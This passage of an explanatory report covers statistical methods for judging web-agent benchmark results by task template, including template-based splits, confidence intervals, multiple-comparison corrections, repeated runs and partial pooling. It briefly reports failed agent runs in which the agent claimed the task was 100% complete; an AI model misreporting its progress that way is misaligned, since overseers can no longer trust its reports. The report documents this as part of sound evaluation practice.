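Developers often divide a benchmark's tasks into a training set and a test set. If they assign each task separately, most templates end up in both sets. Suppose they randomly put 70% of tasks into training, and a test task shares its template with three other tasks. The chance that none of those three is in the training set is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the agent has almost certainly practised the same kind of request with different details.

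*MAG* divided 581 WebArena tasks into 407 for training and 174 for testing, and only 15 of the test tasks had new templates. It trained Qwen3.5 9B in two stages. The model first imitated correct demonstrations, then attempted tasks on the live sites and learned from its own successful runs and some of GPT-5.5's.

| Model | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, not trained on these tasks | 58 of 159 (36.5%) | 7 of 15 (46.7%) |
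| Qwen3.5 9B after the first stage | 11 of 159 (6.9%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B after the second stage | 22 of 159 (13.8%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

The second stage doubled the model's successes on familiar templates and added none on new ones. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the new templates as on the familiar ones, so the 15 tasks don't seem unusually hard. The authors conclude that their training results mostly reflect generalisation within templates.

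Fifteen tasks are too few to establish that warning, though it is sensible. The second stage raised the model's overall success rate by 6.3 points. The same gain on these 15 tasks would have added about one success, so the only evidence for the warning is one missing success. An agent with a 13.8% chance of passing each task would pass one or none of 15 about 37% of the time.

Splitting the data by template would give a much better test:

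1. Group the tasks by template number and assign each whole template to training or testing. Doing this separately for each site keeps the mix of sites similar.
2. Look for templates with different numbers but nearly the same request, and keep them on the same side.
3. Set aside some instances of the training templates as a second test set.
4. Test the agent on both sets before and after training, and compare the improvements.

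An agent that improves as much on new templates as on new instances of familiar ones has learned something more general than the templates, while one that improves only on the familiar ones has mainly learned their procedures. Holding out 60 of WebArena's 241 templates would give about 200 test tasks, compared with the 15 in *MAG*. An untrained agent should also attempt both sets of tasks, in case one set is harder.

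Developers can also hold out whole websites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained on 52 of MiniWeb's sites and tested on the other 13. Two templates on the same site may share menus, so holding out whole sites also tests whether the agent has learned one site's menus.

None of this guarantees that a task is new to the underlying model. WebArena's instructions have been public since 2023. Dong and colleagues point out that public tasks and answers can enter a model's training data, and that an agent with web access may find them during a run. The GPT-5.5 comparison controls for *MAG*'s training, but GPT-5.5 may have been exposed to WebArena elsewhere.

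### Procedures written for the test

An agent can also do well on a template without training on it if its developers supply a procedure. For example, the 2023 agent SteP used 14 workflows that human experts had written for WebArena's tasks, according to *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024). A high pass rate on a template covered by one of these workflows is better evidence that the workflow is good than that the agent could handle an unfamiliar request.

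*ActionEngine* (2026) describes a newer agent that practises automatically. Before the test, it generates and attempts one task from each WebArena template on the four sites it covers, then uses the results to correct its stored map of the site. It doesn't see the test instances or their details, and it can't repair the map during the test. But it has practised every template in the test, so its results don't show how well it would do on a new template.

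The WebArena-Lite audit gives some idea of how much a supplied procedure can help. Its guides came from earlier work on the tasks and listed useful pages, required fields and things to check, but not the answer. For a question about best-selling products, the steps were to open the best-sellers report, set the period to months, enter the dates and run the report.

With a limit of 25 actions, the guides raised GPT-5.5's reviewed total from 57 to 63 tasks. It solved 20 tasks only with guides and 14 only without them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). On the 20 tasks it solved only with guides, its average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. This comparison overstates the guides' benefit, because failed runs often continue to the limit.

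One guide sent the agent to the wrong page for an RSS token, a code that gives access to a news feed. Another gave away an intermediate answer so clearly that the authors flagged it as a possible leak. A supplied procedure can therefore raise or lower a template's pass rate.

Whether this is a problem depends on how people will use the agent. A company that automates the same ten tasks every week can reasonably write instructions for them, and should test the agent with those instructions. But comparing that agent with one that had no instructions would be unfair, and its score wouldn't predict how well it does on other tasks.

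### Finding the cause

A tester should start by reading several runs from the template, including any successes, and look in each failed one for the earliest mistake the agent never recovered from. If most failures begin at the same field or button, the agent probably lacks a particular skill. If they begin in different places, it may be unreliable over long tasks.

The WebArena-Lite reviewers sorted 102 failures in their best setting by cause. In the largest group, 32 runs, the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In 13 runs it ran out of actions before reaching the right page, in another 13 it answered too early, and in eight it left a form or edit unfinished. Scrolling loops could cause failures on many different templates, so a low pass rate on one of them would be weak evidence about that kind of task.

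The tester should rely on the screenshots and the state of the site, because agents often misjudge their own progress. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent reported that the task was 100% complete. The reviewers could measure progress in 40 runs that had used up all their actions, and the task was not complete in any of them.

The next step is to verify the checker's verdicts. If runs marked as failures show correct work, the checker is wrong and the agent may not lack a skill. The tester can also give the checker answers that should clearly pass or fail. A correct answer with a different date format or an extra sentence should pass, and an answer that lists every possible name should fail.

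Tests like these catch obvious faults but can make a checker look better than it is. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested their checkers on 183 successful human demonstrations, the same demonstrations cut off before the last required step, and 183 empty runs. The rule-based checkers were right in 98.9% of cases. On a sample of 120 real agent runs, weighted to represent the full set, they agreed with a human reviewer 88.9% of the time. Agents make mistakes that testers don't think of, so some real passes are worth reading as well.

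Comparing several agents on the same template narrows the possibilities further. If other agents pass, the task is possible, and the problem is probably the failing agent or the way it writes its answers. If every agent fails, the task or checker may well be at fault, but the agents may also share a weakness, as with dragging in MiniWeb. A person can settle this by trying the task and submitting the result to the same checker. If only one agent passes a template that similar agents fail, the tester should find out whether the agent's developers trained it on that template or gave it a procedure.

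Finally, the tester can write new instances of the template and, if possible, new templates that need the same skills. For an agent with a very high pass rate on the original instances, the results might mean the following:

| New instances | New templates with the same skills | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent has the skills and can use them elsewhere |
| High | Low | The agent knows the procedure for this template |
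| Low | High | The new instances are harder, or their checker is faulty |
| Low | Low | The original result depended on remembered answers, easy details or a lenient checker |

If an agent has a very low pass rate on one template, the tester can try it on new templates that need the same skills. Success there would suggest a problem with the original template, such as unclear wording, while failure would make a missing skill more likely. Other agents should attempt the new tasks too, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether a change in the pass rate comes from the agent or from the new tasks being easier or harder.

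## How much can a pass rate from a few instances tell?

A pass rate from three instances is very weak evidence of how an agent would do on others from the same template. An agent that fails all three could still have a true pass rate as high as 70.8%, and one that passes all three could have a true rate as low as 29.2%. Even an agent that passes ten out of ten could have a true rate as low as 69.2%.

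The true pass rate is the share of instances the agent would pass if testers kept writing new ones in the same way. The three figures are limits of 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If testers used this method on many templates, at least 95% of the intervals would contain their template's true rate.

### Working out an exact interval

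The interval for 0 of 3 is easy to calculate by hand. If an agent has a probability p of passing each instance, it fails three in a row with probability (1 − p)³. The higher p is, the less likely this becomes, and the exact method sets the upper limit where the probability falls to 2.5%:

> (1 − p)³ = 0.025
>
> 1 − p = 0.292
>
> p = 0.708

If an agent fails all three instances, the lower limit on its pass rate is 0%, because an agent that can't do the task at all would certainly fail all three. The threshold is 2.5% because the method allows another 2.5% for errors in the opposite direction. If an agent passes all three, solving p³ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 29.2%. For 10 of 10, solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 69.2%.

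An agent with a 50% chance of passing each instance would fail all three 12.5% of the time, so a score of 0 of 3 is consistent with a mediocre agent. An agent with a 90% chance would fail all three only 0.1% of the time.

The calculation treats the three instances as a random sample of all the instances the template could produce. In practice the benchmark's designers choose them, and if they happen to choose short lists, the interval isn't reliable for long ones. The interval also describes uncertainty about instances that weren't tested. If a user only ever needs these three tasks, and the agent behaves the same way every time, 0 of 3 is the exact pass rate for that user.

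### The usual formula fails at 0% and 100%

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the normal approximation. For a pass rate r from n instances, it is:

> r ± 1.96 × √[r × (1 − r) ÷ n]

When r is 0 or 1, the expression under the square root is zero, so the interval has zero width. For an agent that attempts three tasks and fails them all, the formula would give a pass rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty.

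The Wilson interval avoids this problem. The normal approximation estimates the amount of random variation from the observed pass rate, which is why it finds none at 0 of 3. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true rate, works out how much variation that rate would produce, and keeps the rates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the result. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

> {r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √[r × (1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²]} ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

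| Passed | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 70.8% | 0% to 56.1% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 90.6% | 6.1% to 79.2% | −20.0% to 86.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 29.2% to 100% | 43.9% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44.4% to 97.5% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 55.2% to 104.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation when evaluating language models on fewer than a few hundred data points. They give no exact cut-off because the number needed depends on the context.

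To test the different methods, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also did badly. (Resampling three failures can only ever produce more failures.)

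If an agent attempts three questions and all true pass rates are equally likely, it is equally likely to pass 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. Half the time it passes none or all, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate slightly less than half the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all true pass rates are equally likely. After s passes in n instances, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For 0 passes in 3 instances, it runs from 0.6% to 60.2%. This interval always excludes 0%, whatever the results, so the exclusion is not evidence that the agent can ever do the task.

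Wilson intervals do better than the normal approximation in other simulations. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, with samples of 20, the normal-approximation interval contains the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, and the Wilson interval 95.3%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends Wilson intervals for pass rates from 10 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

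However, a good average can hide poor results at particular true rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval contained the true rate as little as 89% of the time, for a sample of 11 and a true rate of 95%. With three instances and the same true rate, the Wilson interval contains that rate only if the agent passes all three, which happens 85.7% of the time. The exact interval contains it 99.3% of the time. For templates with three or four instances, the exact interval is therefore safer, although it is usually wider than necessary.

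Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That rule would exclude most WebArena templates and all 33 ServiceNow templates in the study by Bechard and colleagues. The cut-off is a practical choice, and the exact method still works below it but gives very wide intervals.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose a benchmark has 241 templates with three instances each, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each instance. The chance of failing all three instances of a template is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and so is the chance of passing all three. We would expect about 30 templates with a pass rate of 0% and another 30 with 100%. Although the agent is equally good at every template, a table of these results would seem to show clear strengths and weaknesses.

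The table below shows the expected number of templates, rounded, for this agent and two others:

| Instances passed | 50% chance on every template | 70% chance on every template | Chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 30 | 7 | 60 |
| 1 of 3 | 90 | 46 | 60 |
| 2 of 3 | 90 | 106 | 60 |
| 3 of 3 | 30 | 83 | 60 |

The actual numbers would vary around these averages. In the 50% case, anything from about 20 to 40 completely failed templates would be unremarkable.

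Templates in real benchmarks vary in size, and small ones reach 0% or 100% much more easily. An agent with a 50% chance on every instance will fail all instances of a two-instance template 25% of the time, but all instances of a ten-instance template only 0.1% of the time. A list of the templates with the lowest pass rates will therefore tend to contain the smallest ones.

### Testing whether templates really differ

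A tester can check whether the pass rates vary more than chance would explain:

1. Calculate the agent's pass rate over all instances, p.
2. For each template, compare the number of passes, s, with the number expected from its n instances, n × p. Add up the differences like this:

> X² = sum over templates of (s − n × p)² ÷ [n × p × (1 − p)]

3. Shuffle the passes and failures randomly among all the instances, keeping the size of each template the same, and calculate X² again. Repeat this several thousand times.
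4. Find the share of shuffles in which X² is at least as large as in the real results. This is the p-value.

In the last column of the table above, X² is about 400. After shuffling, it would average about 241 and almost never exceed 300, so the test would clearly show that the templates differ.

The tester can also estimate how much they differ. If every template has n instances and there are T templates, then:

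> ρ = (X² ÷ T − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

This number, the intraclass correlation, is about 0 if results within a template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if the agent passes either all or none of the instances in each template. In the example it is about 0.33. If templates differ in size, a tester can fit a beta-binomial model, which Bowyer and colleagues use for questions that come in groups. The model gives each template its own pass rate and estimates how much those rates vary.

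The WorkBench and ServiceNow results described earlier show more all-or-nothing templates than equal chances of success would produce. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a very strong template effect in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. For one small model, the template explained about three quarters of the variation in success between problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a software-fixing benchmark, the repository (the project a task comes from) explained only 3.4% of the variation for the median system. Neither is a web benchmark, and the maths figure comes from many attempts at each problem, which average out most of the luck, so the share would be lower with one run per problem.

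Excess variation doesn't show that the templates are the cause. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another maths benchmark, by subject and difficulty, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.40. The problems aren't labelled by shared source, and the correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty. Templates in a web benchmark might likewise differ only because one site is harder than the others. To check this, the tester can use each site's own pass rate as p and shuffle results only within that site.

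A significant result also doesn't identify the hard templates. If 60 templates have a pass rate of 0% and chance alone would produce 30, the tester knows that some of the 60 are probably hard for the agent, but not which ones.

### Comparing two agents on one template

The exact McNemar test, which uses only the instances that exactly one of two agents passed, can't give a significant result on a very small template. If there are m such instances and the same agent passed all of them, the p-value is 2 ÷ 2^m:

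| Differences, all in favour of one agent | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

A template needs at least six instances before a comparison of two agents can give a p-value below 0.05, and with exactly six, one agent must pass all of them and the other must fail all of them. With ten instances, if only the first agent passes seven of them, only the second passes one, and the two agents get the same result on the other two, the p-value is still 0.07.

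The same limit applies to repeated runs. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes no significance test for ALFWorld, one of its several benchmarks, because each training method had only four or five runs there. The mid-p version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends, lowers the minimum from six differences to five.

On a three-instance template, the exact test finds no significant difference even when one agent always passes and the other always fails, so this result is not evidence that two agents are similar. *BudgetBench* (2026), a test of memory methods for AI agents, likewise notes that a confidence interval containing zero doesn't show that two methods are equal.

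A Bayesian comparison can suggest a difference between agents much more strongly than the exact test does. Suppose agent A passes all three instances and agent B fails all three. The exact test's p-value is 0.25. But if every true pass rate was equally likely beforehand, and the two agents' rates were unrelated, the probability that A is better on this template is 98.6%. This probability is high partly because the starting assumptions make large gaps between agents common. If two agents usually have similar pass rates, a 3–0 result is more likely to be luck, and the probability should be lower.

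Researchers also disagree about which interval to use for the difference between two agents on the same tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only Bayesian intervals worked well with few questions. Arawjo tested more alternatives and found that Bonett–Price, an adjusted normal-approximation interval, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method.

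### Searching through 241 templates

Luck becomes a bigger problem when a tester looks through all the templates for interesting differences. Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of passing every instance, independently of each other. The chance that one agent passes all three instances of a given template and the other fails all three is 1 in 32. Across 241 templates, we would expect seven or eight such results by luck alone.

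Larger templates alone don't solve this. Even if every template had enough instances for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, 241 tests would produce about 12 false alarms. The simple correction applied earlier to 18 task categories, called the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 241, or about 0.0002. A template needs at least 14 instances before an exact McNemar test can reach that threshold.

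Confidence intervals need a similar correction if the tester wants a 95% probability that all 241 contain the true pass rates. With the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends, the exact interval for 0 passes in 3 instances is 0% to 95.3%.

The Holm procedure is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 241, the next with 0.05 ÷ 240, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

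The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position × 0.05 ÷ 241, and reports that difference and all those before it. If one agent won 9–0 on each of 20 templates, each p-value would be 0.0039. All 20 would pass this procedure, because the limit for position 20 is 0.0041, but none would pass Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore more useful for choosing which templates to investigate, where one false lead in 20 does little harm.

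Agent studies often combine these approaches. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of software interfaces for agents, uses Holm for its seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for comparisons within individual models. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which examines the safety of agents' actions, applies Bonferroni to 18 planned comparisons and treats its breakdowns by scenario as exploratory. Researchers reporting results by template could likewise choose a few comparisons in advance and present the rest as exploratory.

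### Why the worst templates tend to improve

If a tester takes the templates with the lowest pass rates and runs the agent on new instances of them, the pass rates will usually rise, even if the agent hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. These templates scored lowest partly because they are hard and partly because the agent was unlucky, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

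For the agent with a 50% chance of passing each instance, a template's first result is due to chance alone. The 30 or so templates it failed completely and the 30 or so it passed completely would both average 50% on three new instances each.

When templates really do differ, the change is smaller. Suppose their true pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Among templates with 0 of 3 passed, the average true rate is:

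> ∫ p × (1 − p)³ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) ÷ (1/4) = 20%

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Most of these templates are hard for the agent, but on new instances their pass rate would still rise from 0% to about 20% on average. (Partial pooling, which estimates each template's pass rate using the results of the others, allows for this in advance.)

A higher pass rate can easily mislead a developer who rewrites an agent's instructions to fix its 30 worst templates. If the pass rate on those templates rises from 0% to 20%, the new instructions may have done nothing. The developer should compare the old and new instructions on the same set of new instances, none of which were used to choose the templates.

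Repeating the same instances causes less regression if the agent behaves consistently, but the WebSP-Eval retries described earlier show that it may not.

### What small counts are good for

A result of 0 of 3 is a good reason to read the three runs. Reading them takes little time and can reveal a missing skill or a faulty checker, which the count alone can't.

A result of 0 of 3 is more surprising from a strong agent than from a weak one. GPT-4 passed 14.41% of WebArena's instances in 2023, and an agent with that chance on every instance would fail all three about 63% of the time. An agent with a 70% chance would fail all three 2.7% of the time. If the tester chose the template in advance, 0 of 3 from the 70% agent is fairly strong evidence that it does worse on that template than on others. If the tester found the template by searching through all 241, the evidence is much weaker, because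 about seven templates would show 0 of 3 by chance.

Small counts can also disprove absolute claims. One genuine success shows that the agent can do at least some instances of the template, and one genuine failure shows that it isn't perfectly reliable. Three failures make a very high pass rate unlikely, but they don't prove that the agent can't do the task.

*BudgetBench* recommends one to three items per task as a "smoke test", a quick check that the software runs and records its results. It suggests 30 to 50 items per task for rough comparisons between methods, and at least 100 per family of tasks for ranking methods. A single result changes the score by 11 percentage points when there are nine items and by 33 when there are three.

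## What can be done when templates have few instances?

The best solution is usually to write more instances, because only new instances give more evidence about how an agent handles a template in general. Writing them also takes the most work. A tester who can't write more can run the existing instances several times, merge similar templates into groups, or use partial pooling, which also uses the other templates' results.

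| Remedy | Gain | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Less luck in each instance's result | More runs, but no new versions of the request |
| New instances | A more precise pass rate for the template | Writing and checking them, and more runs |
| Merged templates | A more precise pass rate for the group | Averaging unlike tasks |
| Partial pooling | Fewer extreme results due to luck | Hiding a real failure |

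### Running the same instances again

Suppose a template has m instances and the tester runs each of them R times. Let T be the variance between the instances' true pass rates, which is large if the agent finds some instances much harder than others. Let S be the average variance between runs of the same instance, which is zero if the agent always gets the same result. Then:

> variance of the template's mean = T/m + S/(mR)

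The variance of a template's measured pass rate is T/m + S/(mR), where m is the number of instances, R is the number of runs per instance, T is the variance between instances, and S is the variance between runs of the same instance. Adding instances shrinks both terms, but adding runs per instance only shrinks the second towards zero. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one.

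A hypothetical agent A always passes half of a template's possible instances and always fails the other half, so T is 0.25 and S is zero. A hypothetical agent B has a 50% chance of passing on every run, so T is zero and S is 0.25. With three instances and one run of each, both agents' pass rates have a standard error of 28.9 percentage points. Running each instance ten times leaves agent A's standard error at 28.9 points but reduces agent B's to 9.1.

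Some real agents are almost as consistent as agent A. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. At a low reasoning setting, the agent got identical scores in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. Counting a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeded raised the success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

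*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found much less consistency in a closely related model. The benchmark gives an agent an office job for a simulated day, with language models playing its colleagues, and a run succeeds only if the agent meets every requirement. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. In one task, the agent needed a sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new television slot, but it followed this rule in only one of the three runs.

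The tasks probably explain more of this contrast than the models do. CoworkerBench's simulated colleagues write most of their own messages, so the situation changes between runs. Barres and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which favours tasks with uncertain outcomes. On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra was close to the maximum score, which left little room for its results to vary. Very weak agents can be consistent too. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs, passed ten in all eight, and had mixed results on only 35.

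The published counts are enough to estimate S and T. If an agent passes c of R runs of a task, the estimated variance between runs is c × (R − c) ÷ [R × (R − 1)], and S is the average of this over all tasks. T is then roughly p × (1 − p) − S, where p is the overall pass rate. T is nearly the same for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld (about 0.104) and GPT-6.2 Astra on CoworkerBench (about 0.103), but S is about 0.008 for the first and 0.113 for the second, so the agents differ almost entirely in how much their results vary between runs.

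For a template with the same variances, the standard errors would be:

| Variances from | 3 instances, 1 run each | 3 instances, 5 runs each | 3 instances, unlimited runs | 15 instances, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 19.3 points | 18.8 points | 18.6 points | 8.6 points |
| CoworkerBench | 26.8 points | 20.5 points | 18.5 points | 12.0 points |

In both cases, 15 runs on 15 different instances give a more precise result than 15 runs on three instances. This holds whenever T is above zero, because S/(mR) depends only on the total number of runs, while T/m shrinks with every new instance. The values of T here come from whole benchmarks of dissimilar tasks. Instances of one template probably differ less, so repeated runs would give somewhat more precise results than the table suggests.

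Other agents' results are closer to those on CoworkerBench. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared five runs of each task. A run on Agents' Last Exam can pass, partly succeed or fail, and five agents got more than one of these results on 18% to 46% of the 50 tasks tested. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, five agents both passed and failed on 27.3% to 42.4% of tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the mid-range model GLM-5.1 had mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios, though the researchers chose it partly because they expected it to be unstable.

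Five runs don't measure instability very precisely, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had unstable results on 25.3% of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. In a separate set of runs with the same settings on 50 of those tasks, the figure was 46.0%.

A tester can use a small pilot to decide how many repeats are worthwhile. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of an average of n runs:

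> reliability = n × ICC ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

Here ICC is the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. The paper uses the formula to compare agent set-ups on one task, but it works the same way for comparing tasks. Sediqin and colleagues put the ICC at 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 tasks. Two runs would raise the reliability to 0.88 and five runs to 0.95, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats.

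Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same instances, because pairing the results already removes much of the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. If two models score about 50% and answer each question once, an unpaired test needs a gap of 12 points for a significant result. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to 2 to 4.

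Detecting small improvements still takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

Repeats are also the right choice if the user needs only these particular instances, because T/m then doesn't matter.

### Making new instances

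A program can produce new instances by filling in a template's blanks automatically. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, describe how this works for 33 templates in ServiceNow's software:

1. The program picks values, such as a menu name or the contents of a form, and inserts them into the instruction.
2. A setup function prepares the software, for example by creating the records the task needs.
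3. An oracle, which is a hand-written script, completes the task in a browser to show that it is possible.
4. After the agent's run, a validation function checks the result, often by looking up the new record in the database.

The team has to write these functions only once per template. The 12 templates for filtering and sorting lists yield 6,900 instances, and the five for filling in forms yield 5,000. Drouin and colleagues still ran only ten instances of each template to limit the cost of their experiments.

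WebArena has 812 instances, so raising all 241 templates to ten instances each would require 1,598 new ones. If each took ten minutes to write and check, that would be about 266 hours of work. Suppose each run cost $0.53, the average for GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld runs. One run of every instance would then cost about $1,280, compared with $430 now. Running the existing instances five times would cost more, about $2,150, and would be less precise. With the CoworkerBench variances, the standard error for an average template would be about 19 points with five repeats and 15 points with ten instances. (For a template with no passes, the upper limit of the exact interval is 70.8% with three instances and 30.8% with ten.)

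Some templates have fewer than ten possible instances. "Create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" allows only six combinations of Reddit, GitLab and the shop, and adding more would mean building another site.

Generated instances also need checking, because a mistake in the program can affect all of them. For template 270, a program could pick any range of months and take the order counts from the store's database. If it mistakenly included cancelled orders, every new instance would have a wrong reference answer. An oracle that used the same database query wouldn't reveal the mistake, so a person should solve a sample of the tasks independently.

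Barres and colleagues required a correct reference run to pass every check, and 690 deliberately wrong runs, about seven per task, to fail the checks written for them. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, an automatic filter passed 510, and the researchers revised the most promising and accepted 100. A much larger share of new fillings for an existing template should be usable, because each of these candidates was a whole new task and the team also selected for difficulty and variety.

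New instances should differ in more than names. Ten requests to order the same iPad for ten different employees would be almost the same test ten times. The agent's pass rate might look precise, but it would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles orders with unusual options. WorkArena's instances vary more, with filters of one to five conditions and sorts on up to three columns.

A tester can check for variety by counting the oracle's actions, a measure that *WorkArena++* (2024), a harder follow-up to WorkArena, uses to estimate task length. If the oracle needs the same number of actions for all ten instances, they may differ only in names. Before running the agent, the tester should also decide which details to vary. The tester should report the old and new instances separately at first, in case the new ones are easier or harder.

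### Merging similar templates

Merging templates makes results more precise without any new runs. In Drouin and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o passed 80.0% of ten knowledge-base tasks, all from one template, with a standard error of 12.2 points. It passed a similar share, 77.8%, of 90 catalogue-ordering tasks from nine templates, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

Pooling templates is just as useful when they are smaller. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error is about 29 points for one template with three instances, and 13 points or less for five such templates pooled.

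Merged templates may be too different for their average to be useful. GPT-4o passed none of the 60 list-filtering tasks and 10.0% of the 60 list-sorting tasks. A single group for list tasks would show a pass rate of 5%, which hides the complete failure at filtering. Drouin and colleagues write that every model scored 0% on "list-based tasks", although their table shows that every model passed some sorting tasks.

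CoworkerBench's individual checks show a similar contrast. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that posed only technical difficulties and 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness towards colleagues. They passed 76.3% of the other checks that depended on their relationships with colleagues. A single pass rate for all the checks would hide the agents' weakness at discretion.

The tester should therefore group templates that need similar skills, such as those for the same operation on the same site, and choose the groups before seeing the results. Printing each template's counts under the group's pass rate also helps. The shuffling test from the previous section can detect large differences within a group, but with so few instances it will miss many smaller ones.

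### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps a separate estimate for every template but moves it towards the average of all of them. It moves small templates the most, because their own results are the least reliable. The usual method for passes and failures is the beta-binomial model:

1. Describe how the true pass rates vary between templates with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). This is a curve between 0% and 100% with its mean at a ÷ (a + b). It is called the prior, because it describes a template before the tester looks at that template's own results.
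2. Suppose the agent passes s of a template's n instances. If the template's true pass rate is θ, the probability of this result is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s).
3. Multiply the prior by this probability. The result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + n − s), which describes the plausible pass rates for this template.
4. Use its mean as the estimate:

> estimate = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + n)

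The prior has the same effect as adding a passes and b failures to the template's results. A Beta(2, 2) prior, which has its peak at 50%, adds two of each:

| Result | Raw pass rate | Calculation | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 2 ÷ 7 | 28.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 5 ÷ 7 | 71.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 12 ÷ 14 | 85.7% |

The estimate for 10 of 10 stays closer to the raw rate because ten results outweigh the four invented ones. Pooling removes little of the uncertainty about a very small template. For 0 of 3, the middle 95% of the new distribution still runs from 4.3% to 64.1%.

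Beta(2, 2) is only an example. To pool the templates' results, the tester has to estimate a and b from all of them. One way uses the agent's overall pass rate, p, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, from the previous section:

> a + b = 1 ÷ ρ − 1
>
> a = p × (a + b)

In the previous section's example, the agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so p = 50% and ρ is about 0.33. This gives a = b = 1, so the estimate for a template with 0 of 3 successes is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, which matches that section's average for new instances. If ρ is zero, a + b is infinite and every template gets the same estimate, p, because the results show no sign that the templates differ. When templates have different numbers of instances, statistical software can instead find the a and b that make the full set of results most likely.

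The tester can also check whether a beta distribution describes the templates' success rates reasonably well. For the terminal agent with Claude Opus 4.6 in the ServiceNow study by Bechard and colleagues, across-instance pass^k was 78.7% for one instance and 59.6% for three. A beta prior with a = 1.75 and b = 0.47 fits both figures. It predicts that the agent will pass all ten instances on about 38% of templates, close to the observed 40.6%. The fit is worse for the web agent with GPT-5.4, where the same method predicts 25% but the observed figure is 15.2%. The difference is about three of the 33 templates, which could be luck.

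### Does pooling give better estimates?

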